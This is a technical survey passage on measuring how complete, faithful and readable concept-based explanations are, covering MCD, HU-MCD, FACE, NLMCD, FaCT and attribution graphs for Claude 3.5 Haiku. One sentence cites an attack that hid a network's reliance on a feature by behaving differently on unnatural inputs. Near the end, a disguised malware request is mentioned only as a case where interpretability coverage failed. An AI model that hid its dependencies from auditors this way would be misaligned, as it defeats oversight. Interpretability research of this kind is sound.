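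The paper tests monotonicity by taking up to 50 of the most widely applicable explanations for each behaviour and restoring ten random concepts one by one. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the behaviour. The guarantee for abductive explanations therefore holds only with some probability, which is sometimes low. Minimal contrastive explanations do not have this problem, because the paper proves that the simpler check finds the same sets without assuming monotonicity.

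The stricter test does not yield a single answer either. The most thorough search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image for correctly classified cars, and more than 10,000 for lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture. Ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the images of one behaviour, which makes the results more manageable. However, the explanations are not always sensible. For example, one of the five most widely applicable explanations for "ship" in CLIP consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

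### What to report beside the score

An analyst who reports η should state its definition, the layer, the class and the photographs used to find the concepts. The analyst should also report the number of concepts, their total dimensions and the score of a random subspace of the same dimension. To show how much the list of concepts misses in practice, the analyst should give the complement's contribution on new photographs, including the worst cases, and η for the difference between the class and the classes the network most often confuses with it.

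An accuracy-based score should come with the rate at which predictions from the concepts match the network's own, particularly where the network is wrong. Running the same learned mapping on random concepts would show how much of the score comes from the mapping. Any figure that depends on data should come with a description of the inputs, as the errors defined by Kůr and colleagues do. Repeating the discovery with another random seed or grouping method would show whether the division into concepts is stable.

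For the three-channel network, such a report might read: "The two concepts cover two of the three dimensions and score 0.83 for this class, compared with 0.67 for a random plane. The complement contributed 2 of 9 points in one photograph and 10 of 12 in another. The score is zero for the difference between this class and the second class."

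## Do the explanations match the model, and can people read them?

A completeness score doesn't show whether a network depends most on the concepts that rank highest, or whether people can tell what those concepts are. To test the ranking, researchers usually remove concepts from photographs and record how often the network still classifies them correctly. To test readability, they ask people to name concepts or match them to new pictures. MCD does well on the first test but badly when people have to tell its concepts apart, which raises the question of how far a method should adapt its concepts to human readers.

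### Removing concepts in order of relevance

Concept deletion starts with a full photograph and removes concepts one at a time, beginning with the most relevant. If the relevance scores are right, accuracy should fall steeply. Concept insertion starts with a blank picture and reveals the concepts in the same order, so accuracy should rise steeply. Both tests come from research on heatmaps. *Sparks of Explainability* describes the heatmap version, in which researchers remove or restore pixels and measure the area under the resulting curve. A good explanation has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

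The two tests can disagree if concepts can replace each other, just as the insertion and occlusion rules for relevance can. Revealing one of these concepts is enough to restore the right answer, but removing it has no effect unless the other is removed too.

Vielhaben and colleagues ran the deletion test on ten ImageNet classes, using the ResNet50 with updated weights and enough concepts to reach η = 0.5. They divided each photograph into regions by assigning each location to the concept with the highest activation there. They then erased the regions in order of relevance, except those belonging to the orthogonal complement, and filled each gap from its surroundings with a classical inpainting algorithm. ACE has no relevance scores for single photographs, so they removed its concepts in order of their TCAV scores.

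The paper plots accuracy against the share of pixels erased, not the number of concepts removed. Otherwise, a method whose concepts cover large regions would look better because each step erased more of the image.

Accuracy fell faster with standard MCD than with its k-means variant or ACE. With PCA and the orthogonal variant of MCD, accuracy fell after the first concept and then hardly changed. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that these two methods consistently find only one relevant concept.

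The requirement that concepts be orthogonal probably explains much of this. Only one of two orthogonal concepts can include what a dog's head and fur have in common, so the other is rarely the strongest concept anywhere.

But the test also exaggerates the effect, because it assigns each location entirely to the strongest concept there. Suppose the feature vector at one location has four orthogonal parts with lengths 3, 2, 2 and 2. The test assigns the location to the first concept, although the other three have a combined length of about 3.5. PCA needs about 147 concepts per class, and many of them may never be assigned a region. The flat curve therefore shows that the remaining regions matter little, but it doesn't quite show the same for the remaining concepts.

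### How one large concept can win

A method could do very well on this test by treating the whole object as one concept. Suppose a police van fills 40% of each photograph, and accuracy falls from 84% to 10% when the van is removed. A method whose only concept is "van" produces a straight line between these two points.

A second method splits the van into livery, windows and the rest. Removing the livery, which covers 10% of the picture, lowers accuracy only to 75%, because the network can still recognise the van by its windows. Then removing the windows, another 10%, lowers it to 55%, and removing the rest lowers it to 10%. The straight line passes through about 66% and 47% at the same two points, so the single concept appears more faithful, although a person learns no more from it than from a heatmap with the van highlighted.

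Vielhaben and colleagues recognise this problem. They look for a steep decline spread over several concepts, and don't count a collapse after the first concept as a success. This is sensible, but it means that we can't rank the methods from the curve without also judging how finely each one divides the object.

### HU-MCD and FACE

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD, which groups segments that follow the outlines of objects, with MCD and ACE. They used 50 photographs from each of the same ten classes and ranked HU-MCD's concepts by the average relevance of their segments. To keep the averages meaningful, they removed or revealed only concepts present in at least 75% of the photographs.

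HU-MCD did best in both tests. Its lead was smaller for insertion, where its accuracy was either higher than MCD's or about the same. ACE did little better than a random order on insertion. Insertion is harder because the network starts with a fully masked picture.

Some of HU-MCD's advantage comes from how it hides pixels. It uses layer masking, which lets the network ignore the hidden area, whereas ACE fills that area with grey. When Grobrügge and colleagues replaced layer masking with grey fill, HU-MCD's results got worse, whether or not they also cropped and enlarged the segments.

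HU-MCD also produces longer lists of concepts, from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans, with completeness scores from 0.65 to 0.79. In the original MCD experiments, about five concepts were enough to reach a score of 0.5. The comparison supports HU-MCD as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better segments.

Bhusal and colleagues test FACE, which finds concepts that preserve the network's predictions, by removing concepts from the activations instead of masking photographs. They then pass the edited activations to the classifier. For deletion they report the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better in both tests.

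On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion and 0.969 for insertion. CRAFT scored 0.752 and 0.932, and ICE 0.484 and 0.908. One would expect ICE's high insertion score and low deletion score if several of its concepts can replace each other. On the CelebA portraits, FACE's lead over CRAFT was small, at 0.635 to 0.604 for deletion, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.036 over five runs.

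Bhusal and colleagues also use the Gini index to measure how unequally importance is spread over the concepts. They regard a high value as good because a person then has fewer concepts to consider. With 25 concepts, the index reaches its maximum of 0.96 when one concept has all the importance. FACE scored 0.947 for the ResNet-34 on COCO, another photo dataset. By the standard formula, the top concept must then have at least 84% of the total importance on average.

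These figures raise the same problem as the single "van" concept. If one concept accounts for nearly everything, removing it ruins the prediction and restoring it repairs the prediction, so the deletion and insertion scores will both be high. These scores can't show whether the network really depends on a single pattern or FACE has combined several patterns into one.

A few concepts can dominate the deletion test even in very long lists. *FaCT* (2025) compares importance measures on lists of 8,192 to 16,384 concepts. At early layers, it repeats the test without a few "always-on" concepts to check whether the measures can also identify the most relevant of the others.

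### Masked pictures are unlike the training data

Accuracy can fall after deletion because the altered picture is strange, even if the network hasn't lost a concept it needs. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that blacking out small random squares of a photograph makes ResNets more likely to classify it as a maze or a crossword. In their own experiments, removing random squares reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy more quickly than removing the most important regions first. An analyst who looked only at the fall in accuracy would conclude that the random squares mattered more.

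The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If someone blacks out a frog along its outline, the hole is still shaped like a frog. The network may then still give the right class, which makes the frog seem less important than it is.

One response is to retrain the network on masked pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this idea to the ROAR method and adds that a later method, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels instead. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, especially when masks come in many shapes.

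Vielhaben and colleagues chose inpainting because it gives fairly realistic pictures. They left out the insertion test because filling in an almost empty photograph realistically would take a much better algorithm. However, inpainting can restore what it is supposed to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout masked out. A generative model may draw the snout again because that is the most likely thing to find there.

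Layer masking leaves the removed parts of a picture empty instead of filling them in. Using it, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed up to half of each picture in small squares and kept the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet above 70%. This is good evidence that layer masking disturbs the network much less than black or grey squares do. It still disturbs the network somewhat, though, and vision transformers handled missing squares better than the ResNet did with layer masking.

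As a control, an analyst using any of these techniques can also remove random regions of the same size and number. The difference between the two drops in accuracy is better evidence than either drop alone. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* includes such a control.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one concept completely without affecting others. Setting a concept's activation to zero, as CRAFT does, can produce activations that no real photograph would, so moving the test from pixels to activations doesn't solve the problem. They cite an attack that hid a network's dependence on an undesirable feature by making the network behave differently on unnatural inputs.

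The objection is weaker for the last grid of a ResNet than for earlier layers. With a linear head, removing part of a feature vector changes the logit by exactly that part's contribution, even if the remaining vector is unnatural.

Kumar and Ahuja also point out that researchers usually test each new method in their own way. ACE fills pixels with grey, MCD inpaints them, and HU-MCD masks them layer by layer, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Their alternative, SURF, uses a simple linear calculation to predict the network's output for every class from the concepts and their importance scores, then measures the error. It does this without removing anything.

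One test of the measures gradually replaced an explanation's concepts with random ones, which should lower its score. SURF passed, but the measures from ICE and from Yeh and colleagues did not. Neither of those two uses the importance scores, so errors in them can't affect the result. Yeh and colleagues' measure also relies on a learned mapping, which may make up for poor concepts.

This is a strong argument against treating accuracy recovered from concepts as proof of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja also report that many visually convincing methods are not faithful by their measure, but this depends on accepting SURF's requirement that a person should be able to work out the output from the concepts with a simple sum. MCD's relevances meet that requirement by construction, so a fair test of MCD would have to exclude the complement.

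### A test with known answers

Researchers can test concept discovery more directly if they decide in advance which concepts matter. Yeh and colleagues did this with pictures made from 15 possible shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half, in a random colour and position. Every picture had 15 yes-or-no labels, one of which, for example, was "yes" when exactly one of two particular shapes was present. A good method should return the five relevant shapes and ignore the other ten.

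The 20 people who named the shapes were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, and each saw the results of two methods. The table reports their answers and an automatic score of how accurately the best-matching concept direction predicts whether each relevant shape is present. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common answer, out of 5 | Automatic score |
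|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with its usual segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | Not reported |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

For k-means and PCA, as for ACE, agreement among people is a poor guide to how many of the concepts matter to the labels.

Yeh and colleagues found three main reasons for the failures. ACE returned the same shape twice, a PCA concept showed two shapes in every example, and a k-means concept showed a shape that had no effect on the labels. A duplicate or irrelevant shape takes up one of the five places on the list, so the list can't include every shape that matters.

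The test suits the researchers' own method, which learns concepts that help recover the labels. PCA and k-means don't use the labels, so nothing steers them towards the shapes that affect those labels. The known answers describe how the researchers made the labels, so they describe the network only to the extent that it learned the intended rules. Even so, the test can detect a concept that looks clear but is irrelevant, which a study with ordinary photographs could easily miss.

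### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues tested readability with 41 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, along with five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by its ten best examples. They were asked which concept the region belonged to. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

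Each person judged five photographs per method, giving 205 answers per method. The last two rows of the table show how similar the descriptions are in meaning, measured with word vectors, where 1 means the same meaning. If the concepts are good, different people's descriptions of the same concept should score high, and descriptions of different concepts should score low.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
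|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched correctly | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts recognised and given a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Guessing one of the five concepts would be right 20% of the time, so MCD did only moderately better than chance. Yet people recognised about half of its concepts, slightly more than for ACE, although the difference was not statistically significant. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class look very similar. If four of the five seem to show "car", a person can recognise all four and still not know which one matches the highlighted region.

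The descriptions support this explanation. For MCD, the wording of two people's descriptions was only slightly more similar when they described the same concept than when they described different ones. MCD's result also fell the most, by almost 12 percentage points, when the researchers counted only unique descriptions.

HU-MCD's lead is probably too large for small flaws in the study to explain. Participants could choose up to three concepts, so the score expected from guessing depends on how the researchers scored multiple answers. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised all the figures a little.

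The study is limited more by what it measured. Participants matched pictures to other pictures, which is easier with a clearly outlined segment than with a blurred patch. Like the studies of top examples for single units, this one shows that people can see a common pattern, but not that they can use it to predict what the network will do.

### Should a method aim for readable concepts?

The study seems to favour methods that produce readable concepts, but Vielhaben and colleagues have a reason not to aim for them. Training concepts to match human categories changes how a network works if the network is built to make its predictions from those named concepts. When researchers are explaining a finished network, the same training changes only their description of it, and may make the network appear more interpretable than it is.

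Bhusal and colleagues agree that an intuitive explanation may not match the model. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept is the head, while FACE's is the fur on the body. For a "gray hair" class of portraits, CRAFT highlights hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features. Hair is the most intuitive answer, but they argue that the facial features are closer to what the network uses. Their only evidence that FACE is right is its better average scores on the tests, and they did not test these two examples directly. They also acknowledge that they have not studied whether people understand FACE's concepts.

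Grobrügge and colleagues start from the user's needs. Concepts that people can't tell apart are of little practical use, however well they describe the network. If an auditor can't distinguish "livery" from "windows", a precise relevance score for each won't help them find a mistake.

The warning from Vielhaben and colleagues is well founded, because readability is not evidence of faithfulness. *Sparks of Explainability* notes that some methods produce coherent, plausible explanations even for a network with random weights. But the warning doesn't explain MCD's results in the user study. If its concepts had been too unfamiliar to people, few participants would have recognised them. Instead, participants recognised half of the concepts and confused them with each other. The network may contain several nearly identical patterns, or MCD may have divided the feature space badly.

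The warning also applies less directly to HU-MCD than to the method by Yeh and colleagues, because HU-MCD doesn't reward coherent concepts. Its concepts are readable because of the segments it uses, but it may miss patterns that don't fit those segments.

The deletion and insertion results show no sign that HU-MCD's readability makes it less faithful. However, those tests hide whole regions of the picture, which suits concepts made of whole regions. A better way to settle the dispute would be to change something in a photograph and ask people to predict, from each method's concepts, how the class score will change. This would test both whether people can read the explanation and whether it matches the model.

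### Human hands among the tailed frogs

One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" shows human hands. Tailed frogs are small, and the photographs apparently often show someone holding one. Grobrügge and colleagues present the concept as a sign of a spurious correlation, a pattern that often appears with the class in the training photographs but is not a feature of the frog itself.

This example shows why readability matters. Anyone who sees the images will notice the hands and wonder how the model handles a frog that nobody is holding. MCD's coarser regions might have shown the same activations as a patch of frog, fingers and background, which most people would overlook.

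Finding a concept for hands doesn't prove that the network uses hands to recognise frogs. HU-MCD groups segments that are common in photographs of the class, and would probably find hands even if the network gave them no weight for that class. Before concluding that it does use them, an analyst needs to know the concept's relevance in photographs that contain hands. If that relevance is close to zero, the network detects hands but doesn't use them for this class.

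If the relevance is clearly positive, the next step is to compare it with the relevance of hands for similar classes, because people hold other small animals too. If hands raise the logits of all frog classes equally, they may help the network distinguish frogs from buses but not one frog class from another.

The analyst should then change the photographs. Covering the hand should lower the tailed frog logit more than covering an equal area of background. Photographs of empty hands, or of hands holding a different frog, would show whether hands push the network towards "tailed frog" when no tailed frog is present. Photographs of tailed frogs on rocks or in streams would show whether the network is less accurate without hands. The last two tests use unaltered photographs, so they avoid the objection to masked pictures.

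The list also does not rule out other spurious patterns, such as the wet stones around the frog. The 14 concepts for "tailed frog" have a completeness score of 0.68, so one unit of activation in the complement can still change the logit up to 69% as much as one unit within the concepts.

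## Do these measures carry over to vision transformers and language models?

Concepts and prototypes carry over to almost any network because they only require a layer that produces feature vectors. MCD's exact relevance scores and its completeness score also require a linear head. Most transformers end in one, but much of what researchers want to explain happens several layers earlier. At those layers, some researchers no longer require the relevance scores to add up exactly, while others have built a new model in which they do or added an error term for the difference.

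### What depends on the linear head

A transformer divides its input into tokens (patches of a photograph or short pieces of text) and keeps a feature vector for each one. In every layer, attention copies information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. MCD can find concepts and split the feature vectors at any layer, because both steps use only the geometry of that layer's feature vectors.

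MCD's scores work the same way for Swin-T, the vision transformer in the original MCD experiments, as for a ResNet, because both networks average their feature vectors and pass the result to a linear head. Many other vision transformers use a class token, an extra vector that doesn't belong to any patch but gathers information from all of them. If the head receives only this token, MCD can still split the logit exactly, but it can't show where in the photograph each contribution came from.

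Some vision transformers have no classes. DINO learns to represent altered versions of the same picture in the same way, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Neither has a class weight vector w until somebody trains a classification head for it. CLIP compares pictures with text, so the vector for a phrase such as "a police van" can replace w.

A language model has a linear head with one weight vector for every token in its vocabulary, so one could calculate η for the next token "Paris". But concepts in the last layer mostly concern which token comes next, so one would learn little from them about how the model computed the answer.

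### NLMCD: concepts without a linear form

In earlier layers, there is no linear head to justify the assumption that concepts are flat. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) drops this assumption. Its successor to MCD, NLMCD, treats a concept as a manifold, a surface in feature space that may be curved, and describes the manifold by the cloud of feature vectors that lie on it.

For each layer of a vision transformer, the researchers collected about 316,000 feature vectors from a quarter of ImageNet's training photographs. They reduced each vector from 768 numbers to 50 with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of points separated by sparse regions. It determines the number of groups from the data and leaves points in sparse regions unassigned, as noise.

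Every vector then receives a proximity score for each concept, which estimates the probability that it belongs there:

P(this concept) = P(any concept) × P(this concept, given that it belongs to one)

Suppose a patch has a 0.8 probability of belonging to some concept. If it does, the probabilities are 0.75 for "wheel" and 0.25 for "window". Multiplying these by 0.8 gives scores of 0.6 for "wheel" and 0.2 for "window". The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the patch is noise.

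To compare two models, NLMCD runs both on the same photographs and checks which pairs of vectors each model groups together. The two feature spaces don't have to match. If every vector belongs to exactly one concept, the alignment is the share of pairs that both models group together or both keep apart. For example, suppose model A groups four patches as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and model B groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both models put 1 and 2 together and keep 4 apart from 1 and 2. They differ on the other three pairs, so the alignment is 3/6, or 0.5.

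Applying the same calculation to one concept from each model gives the distance between those two concepts. These distances show which concepts the models share. For instance, DINO and the MAE both had a concept for zebra stripes and another for blurriness in their middle layers. But the distances between concepts don't add up to the distance between the models. In the example, all four pairs of concepts are 0.5 apart, a total of 2, while the models are 0.5 apart.

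The alignment also has no correction for chance. Two unrelated ways of sorting vectors into 100 equal groups would agree on about 98% of pairs, because both would separate nearly all of them. A high value on its own therefore means little, and comparing layers can be misleading if the layers have very different numbers of concepts.

### What the comparison found

Vielhaben and colleagues compared four transformers of the same size: CLIP, DINO, an MAE and one trained on ImageNet labels. The models were more alike in their early layers than in their late ones. In CLIP, DINO and the MAE, the concepts changed gradually, with a break around the middle layer. In the model trained on labels, they changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10, where they began to match the ImageNet classes much more closely.

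In layer 11, related concepts, such as those for different dogs, lay close together in the first three models but not in the one trained on labels. The researchers conclude that more supervision is associated with less semantic structure. The evidence is limited because they compared only four models, CLIP had different training data, and they judged the structure partly by looking at maps of the concepts. UMAP also preserved distances much less well in the late layers of the model trained on labels, so it may have caused some of the apparent disorder.

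A separate check compared NLMCD with MCD and k-means. A layer should resemble its neighbours more than distant layers, so the table gives the share of layers that aligned most closely with a neighbouring layer.

| Tokens and method | Trained on labels | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, MCD | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Patches, k-means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patches, NLMCD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
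| Class token, MCD | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Class token, k-means | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Class token, NLMCD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For patches, the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 is one layer out of eleven. For the class token, NLMCD is clearly better than MCD, but so is k-means, by a wide margin, even though it groups points into round clusters and ignores curvature. The result is therefore stronger evidence against measuring proximity by projection onto subspaces than for curved concepts.

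NLMCD gives up the completeness relation because its proximity scores are probabilities, not parts of the feature vector, and so can't be added together to recover φ or the logit. It also has no orthogonal complement. The closest equivalent is the share of vectors classed as noise, which was rather high, but this doesn't measure how much those vectors affect a prediction. One could still measure completeness by how well the proximity scores predict the model's output, as in the framework by Kůr and colleagues. Vielhaben and colleagues instead aimed to summarise representations in order to compare them.

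### From colours to objects

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) also followed concepts through the layers, but treated each neuron as one concept. They used CLIP-Dissect, which labels a neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words best fits the pictures that activate it most. They kept only the neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, usually a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer.

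In all four transformers, most neuron labels in the first layer were colours, but almost none in the last layer were. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons were labelled "green". Textures were common in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started below 100 and roughly doubled. Attention lets a transformer use the whole picture from the first layer, so the architecture doesn't force it to start with simple patterns. Fine-tuning a model for a specific task generally reduced the number of labels and shifted them towards the task.

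The progression from colours to objects is credible because NLMCD, which uses a completely different definition of a concept, shows much the same progression. The count of concepts is less certain. English has few words for kinds of edge or shades of green, so 19 "green" neurons may respond to several different patterns. The cut-off also keeps a similar number of neurons in every layer, even where most labels fit poorly.

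### FaCT: a model whose scores are sums of concepts

*FaCT* restores the exact sum at any layer by changing the model. It starts with a B-cos network, which has no biases and replaces the usual ReLU unit with

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

Here w has length 1, and B is a fixed number that controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as w. For any particular input, the cosine factor is a number, so the unit multiplies the input by fixed weights. A stack of such layers therefore acts on that input as a single matrix, which differs from one input to the next.

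FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer. The autoencoder keeps at most a few dozen of the thousands of concepts in its dictionary at each location. The later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. FaCT needs no complement, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct never reaches the output.

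On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the B-cos networks. Because all classes share one dictionary of concepts, FaCT can show why the network confuses two classes. The network classified one photograph of basketball as volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. A method that finds separate concepts for each class would list similar concepts under both classes without connecting them.

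However, an exact sum doesn't show what would happen without a concept. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. In the sum, all of the 1.8 comes from the first input. But the second input suppresses the output, because if it were 0, the cosine would be 1 and the output would rise to 3.

Removing concepts in order of their contribution reduced the logit faster than removing them in order of Sobol indices or gradients, so contributions are a good guide to importance in practice. But the Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, because the dictionary was so large that the researchers had to estimate the indices from far fewer samples than CRAFT uses.

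### A score for consistent concepts

*FaCT* also introduces the C²-score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different photographs. The score uses DINOv2, a separate vision model that gives similar features to similar parts of pictures. For each photograph, it averages the DINOv2 features over the area where the concept is active. It then calculates the cosine similarity between these averages for every pair of photographs, giving more weight to photographs that activate the concept strongly, and subtracts the similarity for randomly chosen areas.

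This subtraction matters for concepts that belong to a single class. Random areas have a similarity of about 0.40 when the photographs all come from one class, but almost zero across all of ImageNet. Without the subtraction, a method that searches one class at a time would score much higher even if its concepts were no better.

In one comparison, FaCT's concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, while the channels of the B-cos network had 0.09. The score also agreed fairly well with people's judgement. In a study with 38 volunteers, the ranking of concepts by C²-score correlated positively with every volunteer's ratings, and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

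The score still depends on similarity in DINOv2, so it could be low for a pattern that the classifier uses consistently but DINOv2 does not distinguish. The random baseline is also weak because it uses random areas of photographs. A random direction in the network would be a harder comparison, since its top examples can also look coherent.

### Exact by design, but for a different model

FaCT moves the reconstruction error from the explanation into the model, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A developer who is choosing which classifier to deploy can reasonably accept that loss. FaCT is much less useful to an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use, because its explanation applies only to the new model. Even if the two models are similarly accurate, they may make different mistakes or have different reasons for their predictions.

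Knowing a concept's exact contribution does not make the concept understandable. The volunteers gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and *FaCT* does not establish whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

### How researchers describe a language model's features

In a language model, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the feature vector x of a token as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m + e

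apart from a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is its activation, and e is the error. The dictionary can contain millions of features, of which typically only a few dozen or a few hundred are active for any one token.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature by the text passages that activate it most, passages that activate it less strongly, and the output tokens it promotes. The Anthropic team sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable.

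The researchers could test their feature labels unusually strictly on addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had made numerous mistakes when they relied on text examples alone. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse in areas without such clear rules, such as the many kinds of refusal.

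A feature's name can also be too general. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to divide the contexts more finely among features. The researchers therefore group related features by hand.

### Measuring what a dictionary covers

The simplest measure of coverage is the size of the error e relative to x. Like other reconstruction errors, it doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the output. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. They often rescale the result:

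loss recovered = (loss with x removed − loss with x rebuilt) / (loss with x removed − original loss)

This score has the same form as the accuracy-based score by Yeh and colleagues, but its baseline is the loss after removal instead of chance accuracy. Removing a whole layer's activations can ruin the model, which makes high scores easy to reach. Suppose the loss is 3 originally, 10 after removal and 3.35 with the reconstruction. The score is 0.95, even though the loss increase of 0.35 means that the typical probability of the correct token, measured by the geometric mean, has fallen by about 30%.

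Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, rather than reconstructing its own input as a sparse autoencoder does. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features also help predict the outputs of later MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

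When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The test is demanding because errors accumulate from layer to layer and the prompts excluded the easiest predictions. These figures date from March 2025 and concern older models, so they don't show how well current dictionaries cover current models.

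Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely tokens). Matching the top token may therefore require only that part, so a match doesn't show that a dictionary covers the rest of the model.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

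Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph to trace one output. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. These effects add up to the receiving feature's total input, much as MCD's relevances add up to a logit. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates the same kind of graph for models with trained transcoders.

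The sum is exact only because the graph includes error nodes. Each one supplies the difference between an MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction of it. Error nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where they came from.

Two scores measure how much depends on error nodes. Both use absolute values and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes.

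For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. That feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which gives (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

For one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score probably fell much more than the completeness score because separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, and an error node can interrupt a path at every step.

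Researchers also have to decide how much of the graph to show, which is the same problem as setting a completeness threshold. They rank nodes by influence and remove the weakest, which then count as errors. A prompt about an acronym gave these results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

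### Where the comparison with MCD breaks down

Error nodes and MCD's orthogonal complement both contain whatever the listed concepts leave out, so the decomposition is exact when they are included. But the complement is a fixed subspace of the feature space, while the error changes with every token and can point in any direction, even along a feature in the dictionary.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only one may be active at a time. The best reconstruction of (3, 1) is then (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). MCD's completeness score, η, would still be 1, because the two directions span the whole plane. Dictionaries for language models usually contain many more features than the layer has dimensions, so they would normally span its whole space and have an η of 1, whatever their quality. Their reconstructions are inexact because only a few features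 may be active at once.

The graph scores also use absolute values, so they don't measure shares of a logit. If two features contribute +5 and −4 and an error node contributes +1, the error node has 10% of the absolute direct influence but contributes half of the total of 2. MCD's relevances would show this because they keep their signs.

Unlike MCD's relevances, the effects in an attribution graph don't show exactly how the output would change without a feature, because the graph matches the model only for the original activations. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the graph's simplified model and the real one, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph still helped predict which features affect each other. Its influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects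 of switching features off.

Coverage can be worst for the prompts that matter most to safety. In one case, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Such text is rare in training data, which probably makes it harder for the transcoder to reconstruct.

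Other gaps don't affect the scores. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model took the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. That step depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given, so the missing explanation adds no error nodes and lowers neither score.
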